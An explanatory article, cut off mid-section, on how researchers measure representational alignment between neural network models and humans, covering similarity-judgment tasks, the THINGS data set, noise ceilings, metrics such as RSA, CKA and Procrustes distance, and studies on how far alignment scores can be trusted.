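# How the Internal Representations of AI Models Differ from Those of Humans

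## What an internal representation is and what counts as a match

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems for images, sound and text, turns each input into patterns of numbers, which are its internal representations of that input. Human brains also form representations, as patterns of activity across nerve cells. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning study how far the representations of different systems agree, and call the degree of agreement representational alignment. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying question to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experience the same colour differently.

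### From an input to a point in a space

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels enters the network as 270,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, which often replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and one layer's activations are the next layer's input. Layer k computes hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where h₀ is the image, Wₖ holds the layer's weights, bₖ holds its constants, and σ is the fixed function. The last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each of 1,000 object names.

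Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are mostly right on a large set of examples. Nobody prescribes what the layers between input and output should compute. How they organise information results from the task, the data and the network's design, and it need not resemble how a person's brain does it.

Researchers can record a model's activations directly. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) fed photographs to AlexNet, an early image classifier, and recorded the last layer before the output, which has 4,096 units. Each photograph became a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and a set of 120 animal photographs became a table with 120 rows and 4,096 columns. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, an embedding fixes a point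 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where distance is calculated the same way. The choice of layer matters. In AlexNet, agreement with human judgments rose from layer to layer, peaked at the last layer before the output, and then fell.

The brain can be described in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat a brain region as a space with one dimension per neuron, and the activity that an object evokes as a point in that space. In their account, the geometry of these points defines the representation, because it determines how far apart the objects lie and therefore which distinctions between them the region keeps or discards.

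Distance is meaningful because a later layer or another brain region receives only these numbers. The system tends to treat inputs with nearly the same numbers in nearly the same way, and what it has learned about one tends to carry over to the other. The psychologist Roger Shepard described a behavioural counterpart, in which the probability that a person or animal generalises from one item to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, report that this holds for cases as different as goldfish discriminating hues and people categorising vowels. Such studies typically derive the distances from subjects' confusions between stimuli, so the law describes how generalisation varies with distance but is weaker evidence that any such space exists in the brain.

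A standing objection to any claim of similarity is that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. How similar two differently coloured weights are, for example, depends on whether colour or heaviness counts. Edelman and Shahbazi reply that a system learns which respects matter by tracking the consequences of its actions. If they are right, models and people have an obvious reason to diverge, because a classifier has learned the respects that matter for labelling photographs with 1,000 names, while a person has learned those that matter in everyday life.

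Six kinds of model recur in comparisons with people:

- A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, so that it applies the same pattern detectors at every position.
- A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and, layer by layer, updates the numbers for each patch with a weighted mixture of the numbers for the others.
- A self-supervised model learns without human labels, from a task that the data supply, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture.
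- An image-text model such as CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that a picture and its own caption land close together in one shared space.
- A large language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text.
- A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, usually by passing image embeddings into a language model.

These labels overlap, since some name a design and others a way of training. Many vision transformers are also self-supervised.

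### Inferring the human side

Peterson and colleagues could read out AlexNet's representation, but nobody can do that with a person's, so they inferred it from similarity judgments. Participants rated pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), with ten ratings for each of the 7,140 possible pairs in a set of 120. Across six sets, such as animals, fruits and furniture, this took 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. Ratings can be used to infer a representation because a table of similarities between items corresponds mathematically to an implicit arrangement of those items as points.

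*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) lists several ways to measure similarity indirectly, without asking people for ratings. People confuse similar stimuli more often, falsely recognise a new item more readily when it resembles items they have studied, and take longer to decide that two similar things are different. Researchers also use how people sort things into categories and the pattern of their errors.

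Brain recordings are less indirect evidence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons, while electrodes, used mostly in animals, record single cells. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* reports that, across the senses, distances between neural patterns often track perceived similarity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a partial match between human judgments and activity in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Both separate animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the judgments also emphasise the divisions between human and nonhuman and between natural and man-made. A model could therefore agree well with a person's cortex and less well with the same person's judgments, so any claim about "the human representation"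 depends on how researchers measured it.

There is also a limit in principle to what behaviour alone can reveal about a representation. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, examined a dispute over whether mental images are picture-like or consist of abstract propositions. He showed that wide classes of different representations can yield identical predictions about behaviour, because a theorist can always offset a change in the representation with a change in the process that operates on it. He concluded that the form of the representation remains an open question without decisive physiological data. Similarity ratings are behaviour too, and they depend on how a person makes the judgement as well as on what the person has in mind. They can show which things a person treats as similar, but not the form in which the person represents them.

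### Matching relations instead of codes

We may not need the code to compare a person with a machine. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an internal representation need not resemble its object, but the relations among representations should correspond, at least approximately, to the relations among their objects. They called this a second-order isomorphism. In *Characterizing information processing in human (and animal) brains*, Op de Beeck (2019) places their statement of it at the start of the study of representational geometry. In Shepard and Chipman's example, nothing square has to exist in the head of someone who sees a square, but the representation of the square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light or the taste of a persimmon.

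Suppose one system encodes a sheep as (0, 0), a goat as (5, 0) and a cake as (5, 12). Another system uses three units and encodes them as (7, 7, 7), (7, 7, 17) and (7, 31, 17). The codes differ in length and share no numbers. In the first system, the distances are 5 from sheep to goat, 12 from goat to cake and 13 from sheep to cake. In the second, they are 10, 24 and 26. Every distance is doubled but the arrangement is otherwise the same, so the two systems match perfectly by the second-order standard.

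To compare a network's code directly with a brain's, a researcher would have to know which unit corresponds to which voxel or neuron, and this is usually unknown. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, avoid the problem by comparing the two systems' tables of distances between items. Several formulas exist for scoring how well the tables match. The same method can be used to compare two people, two species, or two kinds of recording.

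Similarity structure can also be compared between two kinds of input. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) collected judgments of how similar natural scenes are and, separately, how similar their captions are. The two sets of judgments shared a structure, even among participants who had not seen the pictures before judging the captions. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies the idea inside models, testing whether the concepts in one domain are arranged in the same way as those in a distant domain. It compares only the rank order of similarities.

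Such comparisons normally assume that the researcher knows which item in one system corresponds to which in the other, because both systems received the same stimuli. This knowledge is useful but not always necessary. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a method by Goldstone and Rogosky that recovers the pairing of concepts from the relations among them within each system.

### A common framework

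Three disciplines developed these methods largely separately, so the same ideas have different names. Muttenthaler and colleagues propose a shared description with five components, each of which the researcher partly controls. The data are the stimuli. The systems are the two things being compared, each with an internal state for every stimulus. The measurements are what the researcher records of those states. The embeddings are the representations the researcher infers from the measurements, and the alignment function turns the two embeddings into one score. The table applies this description to Muttenthaler and colleagues' own example, a monkey–human comparison, and to the study by Peterson and colleagues.

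| Component | Monkey and human | People and AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One set of images | 120 photographs of animals |
| Systems | A macaque and a person | Online raters and an image classifier |
| Measurements | Electrode recordings and fMRI, both from inferotemporal cortex | Ratings of pairs; activations of the last layer before the output |
| Embeddings | A dissimilarity matrix for each | Averaged ratings; similarities computed from the activations |
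| Alignment function | For example, a correlation between the matrices | A correlation between the two sets of similarities |

In symbols, f and g are the systems and s₁ to sₙ the stimuli. The measurements are X = μ(f(s₁), …, f(sₙ)) and Y = ν(g(s₁), …, g(sₙ)), the embeddings are v = φ(X) and w = χ(Y), and the score is δ(v, w), which by their convention is zero when the embeddings coincide. A poor score can come from a difference between f and g, but also from the stimuli, noise in μ or ν, a badly chosen layer, or δ.

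Researchers use these methods with three aims. Measuring means computing the score for two systems as they are. Bridging means bringing two representations into a shared space to compare or pool them, as neuroscientists do when they map fMRI responses from different people onto common dimensions. Increasing means making the systems more alike, for instance by training a small network to imitate a large one. Muttenthaler and colleagues allow an increase to come from a change either in the system's representations or in how researchers measure them. One of their examples is a learned linear transformation that brings a vision model's embeddings closer to human similarity judgments without changing the underlying network.

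### Accuracy, behaviour and values

Two systems can be equally good at a task without organising the world in the same way. A car enthusiast and a vision model might both name the make of every car in a set of photographs and label every airplane correctly. The enthusiast will also see that cars and airplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal, but the model may not. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives a similar example of a system that can identify hundreds of car makes and models but might still fail to capture what cars share with airplanes.

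Correct labelling requires only that some boundary separate one category's points from another's. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that such a boundary can exist when the points form one continuous cloud, when they form two tight clusters, or when all the members of a category fall on a single point. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, though the distances between points differ. In a study by Peterson and colleagues, three newer classifiers made at most half as many errors as AlexNet, yet most of the classifiers predicted human similarity ratings about equally well. Even in the best of them, the animal photographs lacked the distinct clusters and intuitive hierarchy that appeared in people's ratings.

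Agreement in behaviour, where two systems give the same responses to the same items, is a stricter test than equal accuracy, but it does not show that their internal representations match. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce the same ordered list by different steps. It is safer to infer an internal difference from a difference in behaviour, because if two systems respond differently, they differ in their representations, in how they turn representations into responses, or in both.

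Value alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend, is separate from whether its representations match human ones. A swindler and an honest dealer may categorise the world in the same way, including what counts as a lie, yet want different things. A system could also do a narrow job exactly as its users wish while grouping objects in ways none of them would recognise. Muttenthaler and colleagues see a hint that human-like representational structure could help with value alignment in work by Zou and others, who found dimensions in a model's activations related to honesty and manipulated them to make honest behaviour more likely. This is weak evidence, because a researcher can steer a model along a direction in its own representational space whether or not that space resembles a human one.

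## How human and model representations are scored against each other

Researchers make choices at every step of a comparison, from the stimuli to the scoring formula, so two studies of the same model can report different degrees of alignment.

### Stimuli and human judgments

The stimuli determine which differences a study can detect. A set of only animals cannot show whether a model separates animals from plants, and a set of very different objects reveals little about how it arranges breeds of dog. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) introduced a data set called Levels that tests these cases separately. Some of its questions compare images from broadly different categories, some compare images within one category, and some combine two images from one category with one from another.

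Researchers mostly collect similarity judgments in three ways. The most direct is to ask people to rate pairs of items on a scale. But two people who find a pair equally similar may give it different ratings, and the method assumes that people can express similarity as a number. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Peterson and colleagues were able to collect ratings for every pair in a set of 120 photographs, but a set of 1,854 has 1,717,731 pairs.

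In a multi-arrangement task, participants arrange images on a computer screen so that the distances between them reflect how similar they are. Each placement sets an image's distance to all the others at once. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses two such data sets, one with 118 photographs and the other with 144, each from 20 people. Because the screen is flat, participants can place at most three images at equal distances from one another.

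In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. They don't have to interpret a scale or know how similar any two items are. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, a study of 600 photographs of materials, uses a variant in which people see a reference image and pick which of two others is more like it.

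The third item provides context that can change which items people judge to be similar. People in the materials study judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but not when it was tin. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato, which people might group with lipstick for its colour or with a rock because both can be thrown. To get a single similarity score for two items, researchers take the probability that people keep them together, averaged over many third items. This average is convenient for comparison with a model, but it discards how similarity changes with context.

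### The THINGS data

Most of the odd-one-out results for objects rest on THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The objects are meant to represent what American English has names for. For the odd-one-out task, researchers showed one photograph of each object, without a label. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the data cover fewer than one in 200.

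The participants were workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives their mean age as 37, although more than 5,000 did not report their age. Some answered carelessly, and Zheng and colleagues removed nearly 9% of the roughly 1.5 million choices in an early release because participants had answered unusually fast, left blanks or kept favouring the same response. A THINGS score therefore compares a model with an average over online workers who judged one particular photograph of each object.

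### Fitting a sparse embedding to human choices

With so few of the possible triplets judged, researchers need a way to fill in the rest. Zheng and colleagues did this by giving every object a list of numbers and adjusting the numbers until they predicted people's choices. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … + xᵢₚxⱼₚ

The probability that a person picks i and j as the most similar pair in a triplet {i, j, k} follows the softmax rule, which turns similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

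P(i, j together) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Fitting means finding the numbers that minimise

−(average log probability of the pairs people chose) + λ × (sum of all the numbers)

subject to the condition that no number is negative. Because of this condition, each number can stand for how much of some property an object has, and properties cannot cancel each other out. The penalty, whose strength λ the researchers set by testing on choices kept out of the fit, pushes a number to zero unless it improves the predictions. This is what makes the embedding sparse: in the 2019 version, the median object had non-zero values on 14 of 49 dimensions.

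For the full data set, Hebart and colleagues gave each object 90 random starting values between 0 and 1, one for each dimension. They fitted these values, then deleted every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. They repeated the procedure from 72 random starting points and kept the solution whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the others. Nobody specified its 66 dimensions in advance, but many are easy to name, such as colourful or animal-related. One of the researchers inspected the dimensions and labelled them by hand.

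This embedding predicts 64.13% of choices that were not used to fit it. It predicts average similarities much better than individual choices. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 48 objects, each from a different category, after removing from the training data every triplet that contained two of them. Their embedding predicted only 59.2% of individual choices, but its pairwise similarities correlated at 0.90 with those measured from people. Each pair of objects appears with 46 different third objects, so much of the noise in individual choices averages out.

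The individual dimensions are less certain than the similarities. When Zheng and colleagues refitted their model from new random starting points, an average of about 39 of the roughly 49 dimensions in one fit had a correlation of 0.8 or more with a dimension in another.

The same method works on a network. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) treated the image classifier VGG-16 as another participant. They recorded activations in its last layer before the output for 24,102 images of the THINGS objects, found the most similar pair in each of 20 million triplets, and fitted a sparse embedding to these simulated choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions, while one fitted to human choices in the same way had 68. Researchers can compare these dimensions to see which properties each system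 uses, whereas a single score would show only how far the two agree.

### From a model's layer to its choices

A network has many layers, and no rule determines which one to compare with people. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that agreement with people peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on pairs of images and text. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues scored the last two layers of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and reported the better result. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores is a mild form of fitting, even if a study describes its evaluation as involving no fitting.

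In zero-shot evaluation, the embeddings stay as they are. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of each pair of images in a triplet,

Sᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (|xᵢ| |xⱼ|),

took the pair with the highest value as the model's choice, and counted the remaining image as its odd one out. The score is then

odd-one-out accuracy = (triplets where model and person pick the same item) / (all triplets).

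Random guessing gives 33.3%. The measure depends only on which pair in a triplet is closest, so a near tie counts as much as an obvious choice, and the order of the other two pairs makes no difference. Because this version uses cosine similarity, the length of each embedding and any rotation of the whole space also don't affect the score.

Researchers can also prompt a model to do the task itself. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels this way. Prompting works even when a company does not release a model's activations. However, the answers are only indirect evidence of the model's representations, because they are behaviour and also depend on the wording of the instructions.

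To get probabilities instead of a single choice, researchers apply the softmax rule to the model's similarities, usually with a temperature T:

P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

A low temperature gives the model's top choice a probability close to one, and a high temperature brings all three probabilities close to a third. The temperature never changes which item is most likely. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the three similarity values, so adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change the probabilities.

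These probabilities also make linear probing possible. A probe multiplies every embedding by a matrix W, so the similarity of images i and j becomes (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ). Researchers choose the W that makes people's choices most probable, subject to a penalty on large entries. They then score the transformed embeddings on objects left out of the fit, because otherwise the probe could score well by memorising where particular objects belong.

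A full probe is very flexible. For a layer with 4,096 units, W has almost 17 million entries, several times the number of choices in THINGS. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) also tests restricted probes, including one that can only strengthen or weaken each existing unit, and changes the penalty on W. The usual penalty pulls W towards zero, and a strong one can make a model score worse than it would with no probe. The paper's penalty pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves the original arrangement intact.

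A high zero-shot score means that the model's own arrangement of objects resembles people's, while a high probing score means that a human-like arrangement can be produced by reweighting and mixing the model's features, even if those features had little influence on its original similarities. A probe cannot add a distinction that the layer lacks, but it can hide large differences in how much weight the model and people give to each distinction. Avitan and Golan found that probing also makes models hard to tell apart.

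### The noise ceiling

No model can match every human choice, because people disagree. If 20 of 30 people pick one item in a triplet and 10 pick another, the best single answer matches two thirds of their choices. The noise ceiling is this best possible rate averaged over many triplets. If the ceiling is 67.8%, a model that scores 50.6% is halfway between chance (33.3%) and the ceiling.

Estimating the ceiling requires many answers to each triplet. Hebart and colleagues used sets of 1,000 random triplets, calculated the share of people who gave the most popular answer to each, and averaged the shares. They note that this slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it always uses the most popular answer in the sample. If 25 people answered at random, the most popular of the three answers would get about 43% of the votes on average, well above a third.

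Avitan and Golan avoided this by leaving out one person at a time, predicting that person's choice from the majority of the others, and counting how often the prediction was right. This method can err in the opposite direction. If 30 people split evenly between two answers to a triplet, the remaining 29 always favor the answer that the left-out person didn't choose, by 15 to 14. Every prediction is therefore wrong and the triplet contributes zero, although a model would be right half the time.

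Some studies report both kinds of estimate as bounds. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people judged which of two sentences was more probable. The lower bound comes from predicting each person's judgments from the other nine people's votes, and the upper bound also includes the person's own vote. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does the same for similarity rankings, using averaged ranks instead of votes.

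Published ceilings for THINGS differ by up to about two percentage points:

| Ceiling | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues | Stated as the human noise ceiling; equal to two thirds |
| 67.22% | Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues | 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets |
| 67.3% | Zheng and colleagues | Most popular answer, 614 triplets with at least 20 answers each |
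| 67.8% | Avitan and Golan | Majority of the other people, 1,000 triplets with about 30 answers each |
| 68.91% | Hebart and colleagues | Most popular answer, original set of repeated triplets |
| 68.74% and 67.67% | Hebart and colleagues | Most popular answer, two newer sets of 1,000 triplets |

The ceilings in the table come from different triplets, numbers of people and formulas. Several are uncertain by about one point in either direction, so most of the differences between them are no larger than the uncertainty. The 66.67% figure may be rounded. The choice of ceiling still affects how close a model appears to be to people. A model that agrees with 61.7% of human choices is 5 points short of the lowest ceiling and 7 points short of the highest.

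When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the ceiling rose to 86.34%. This is an upper limit, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their answer. It still suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from stable individual differences rather than noise, so the usual ceiling limits only how well a model can predict an unspecified person.

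A model can also score above a reported ceiling without being more humanlike than people are. On the Levels triplets with two images from one category and one from another, the image classifier ViT-L scored 93.67%, against a ceiling of 89.21%. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues explain that their models are scored against the majority answer, which is more stable than the individual answers used to measure agreement between people.

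For brain recordings, the ceiling is the share of variance that comes from the stimuli:

ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Averaging over repeated presentations reduces the noise. If signal and noise have equal variance, the noise ceiling is 50% for a single presentation and 92% for the average of twelve. In THINGS, where people in the scanner saw 100 test images twelve times each, the ceiling reached 80% in early visual cortex.

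### Comparing whole geometries

Odd-one-out accuracy needs a choice for each triplet, while other measures compare all the stimuli at once. Suppose X is a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit of the model, and Y is the corresponding table for a brain region, another model, or an embedding fitted to human choices.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** correlates the two systems' tables of distances:

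RSA = correlation(distances in X, distances in Y)

Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. Any distortion that keeps this order, such as squaring every distance, leaves the score unchanged. With ordinary straight-line distances, shifting or rotating the whole arrangement also leaves the RSA score unchanged, but this isn't true for every definition of distance. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, for example, correlated the activation patterns themselves. The overall strength of each pattern doesn't affect this measure, but rotation can.

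**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses dot products in place of distances. K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of stimuli in one system, L = YYᵀ holds those in the other, and H is a matrix that subtracts the means:

CKA = trace(KHLH) / √[trace(KHKH) × trace(LHLH)]

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and trace(KHLH) is large when pairs that are similar in one system are also similar in the other. The CKA score lies between 0 and 1. It ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale, but unlike rank-based RSA, it depends on the sizes of the similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn in their survey of the field that "CKA" refers to more than one quantity. This formula contains a biased estimate, other researchers have proposed corrected versions, and the choice of version can change the score considerably.

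**Procrustes distance** lays one set of points over the other. After centring both tables, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together and measures what remains:

Procrustes distance² = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If one system has fewer units, researchers add columns of zeros to its table. Shifts, rotations and reflections don't affect the distance, and neither does overall size if both tables are first scaled to the same size. Stretching a table more in one direction than another does affect it. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation between the two aligned tables instead of the distance, so a higher number means a better match.

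**Linear predictivity** removes the restriction to rotations. It finds any matrix M that best predicts Y from X, then tests it on new stimuli:

M = the matrix that minimises ‖Y − XM‖²

linear predictivity = correlation(Y for new stimuli, XM for new stimuli)

The new stimuli are essential because a model with more units than there are stimuli can usually fit the original responses perfectly. Without a penalty on M, invertible linear changes to X do not affect the score, even when they stretch X extremely. The score also does not reflect anything X contains that Y lacks, so it can change when researchers predict X from Y instead.

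| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy | Closest pair in each triplet | Size of the margin, order of the other two pairs, rotation, length of each embedding |
| Odd-one-out accuracy after probing | Closest pair after a fitted transformation | Size of the margin, and much of the difference in how strongly features count |
| RSA with straight-line distances and ranks | Order of all the distances | Shift, rotation, scale, any distortion that keeps the order |
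| CKA | Centred dot products | Shift, rotation, scale |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | Shift, rotation, and scale if standardised |
| Linear predictivity | Responses predicted for new stimuli | Any invertible linear change to the predictor, and its surplus information |

Regression and RSA can give very different scores for the same pair of systems, as an example from Muttenthaler and colleagues shows. In one system, 99% of the neurons carry signal A and the rest carry signal B, while the other system has the proportions reversed. Regression scores the two as identical because either can be reconstructed from the other, but RSA scores them as very different. If each system has 100 neurons, the squared distance between two stimuli in the first system is 99 times the squared difference in A plus the squared difference in B. In the second system, B gets the factor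 of 99 instead. Both results are correct, because the systems contain the same information but weight the two signals very differently.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They give the distances between four items for people and for a model, with ranks in brackets.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Leek–cabbage | 0.10 (1) | 0.20 (1) |
| Lizard–dog | 0.40 (2) | 0.80 (4) |
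| Lizard–cabbage | 0.80 (3) | 0.40 (3) |
| Lizard–leek | 0.90 (4) | 0.30 (2) |
| Dog–cabbage | 0.95 (5) | 1.00 (6) |
| Dog–leek | 1.00 (6) | 0.90 (5) |

For RSA with Spearman's correlation, we square the difference between the two ranks in each row and add up the squares, which gives 0 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. For six pairs without ties, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × 35) = 0.71. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the distances themselves, gives 0.47 for the same table.

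The four items form four triplets:

| Triplet | People's odd one out | Model's odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Leek, cabbage, lizard | Lizard | Lizard |
| Leek, cabbage, dog | Dog | Dog |
| Lizard, dog, cabbage | Cabbage | Dog |
| Lizard, dog, leek | Leek | Dog |

The model's choice matches people's on two of the four triplets, an odd-one-out accuracy of 50%. The model groups the lizard with the vegetables, so its choice differs from people's on both triplets that contain the two animals. The error has less effect on the rank correlation, because leek and cabbage are still the closest pair and the dog is still far from both vegetables.

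The softmax rule gives the probability of the model's wrong answer. If similarity is 1 minus distance and the temperature is 1, the model picks dog as the odd one out of lizard, dog and cabbage with a probability of 45%, and cabbage, the human answer, with a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 0.1, these probabilities become 98% and 2%. Accuracy is the same at both temperatures because dog remains the most likely choice.

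Real networks make this kind of error too. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that the image classifier ViT-B placed its representations of lizards close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

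## How far an alignment score can be trusted

Researchers often use alignment scores to decide which of several models represents the world most like people do. They cannot check the answer directly, because nobody knows the human representation. But they can test the method by substituting a model for the people. They then know the right answer and can see whether the scores identify it.

### A test with a known answer

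Avitan and Golan ran such a test, called model recovery, on odd-one-out accuracy after linear probing. They first fitted a full linear transformation of each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. The set included image classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models. Each simulated experiment then had four steps:

1. Take one fitted model as the source of the data, with its temperature set so that its choices vary as much as people's.
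2. Draw its choices for random triplets that are not in THINGS.
3. Go back to the original embeddings of all 20 models, including the source, and fit a new transformation of each to these choices.
4. Score all 20 models on images left out of the fit. If the method works, the source scores highest.

They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 amounts of training data. Random guessing would identify the source model 5% of the time. The method succeeded less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, and less than 50% with 100,000. Its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets, which is nearly as much data as the whole of THINGS.

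Adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70%. Identifying only the source's general type was not much easier. In the larger set, the winner matched the source's kind of training (supervised, self-supervised or image-text) in 73.7% of simulations and its kind of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%, although a random guess between two architectures would often be right.

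### Why the wrong model can win

Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 features, since models with more features have more weights to fit and might have an advantage. This did not improve recovery. Their regression analysis linked the errors mainly to how much the fitting had changed each model's geometry.

Before fitting, the correlation between two models' tables of distances was typically between 0.2 and 0.5. Fitting moved all the models towards the geometry of an embedding fitted directly to people's choices, which made them much more alike. A source model whose geometry had to change a lot was more likely to be outperformed on its own simulated data. This is probably because the simulated choices come from the source model's transformed embedding, while in step 3 the source model starts again from its original embedding and has to relearn the change from noisy choices. A competing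 model that started close to the human-like geometry has less to learn. One such model, a version of CLIP with a convolutional image network, repeatedly performed best on data that other models had produced.

The same effect appears in the scores on real human choices. Without fitting, the classifier ViT-L/16 agreed with 53.7% of choices and this version of CLIP with 47.8%. With a full probe, they reached 59.3% and 59.6%. Across all 20 models, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 17 points to 9. A more flexible fit therefore predicts people better but makes it harder to tell which model was already like them. Choosing the method with the highest accuracy is a mistake for someone who wants to know which network organises objects as people do, though it is fine for someone who only wants predictions.

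The exact success rate depends on the 20 models, and Avitan and Golan caution that little can be inferred from it about brain recordings, which are continuous and have many values per stimulus. The simulations were also easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidate models. In a real study the source is a person, so it is never among them. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing stimuli on which the models give different answers, and restricting the transformation, for example by preventing features from cancelling each other out.

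### Different measures can rank models differently

Changing the measure can also change the result. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set two requirements for a good measure. It should register a difference when a representation loses information that matters, and little difference between two copies of a network trained from different random starting values. To test measures on the language model BERT, they deleted the principal components of its last layer (the directions along which its activations vary), starting with the smallest, and checked how well a simple classifier could still read the sentiment of a sentence from what was left. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

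| Measure | Components deleted before the difference exceeded that between two training runs | Sentiment accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

CKA scores barely changed when most of the useful information was lost. Canonical correlation, which looks for the directions in two systems that correlate best, did better here but failed the other requirement, because it rated the seventh layers of two training runs as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise, but on some of the harder tests no measure did better than chance.

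Wu and colleagues tested how well different similarity measures separate families of vision models. Across 35 models, two from the same family scored as more similar than two from different families about 93% of the time with RSA, 90% with Procrustes alignment and 81% with linear predictivity, where chance is 50%. This fits the model-recovery result, since linear predictivity, the most flexible measure, separated the families least well. However, the test assumes that models in the same family are more alike, and a measure that separates families well is not necessarily good at showing which family is closest to people.

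Rankings diverge most when studies use different human data as well as different formulas. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compares 69 measures of alignment with primate brains and behaviour across 80 vision models. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two best models overall on Brain-Score, a benchmark that averages neural and behavioural scores, came 71st and 75th on the neural scores alone. In a set of 42 models, odd-one-out scores were more closely related to the match with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than to other behavioural scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Soni and others that also found inconsistent rankings.

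If all these measures are sound, human-likeness is not a single quantity, and a model can resemble people closely in some ways but not others. Low correlations could also mean that some of the measures are poor, and the correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Simple features can dominate a score

Similarity scores can also mislead when researchers use them to infer that two systems compute the same things. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer depended on a simple feature and the other on a complex one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in its last layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the complex feature for only about 5%.

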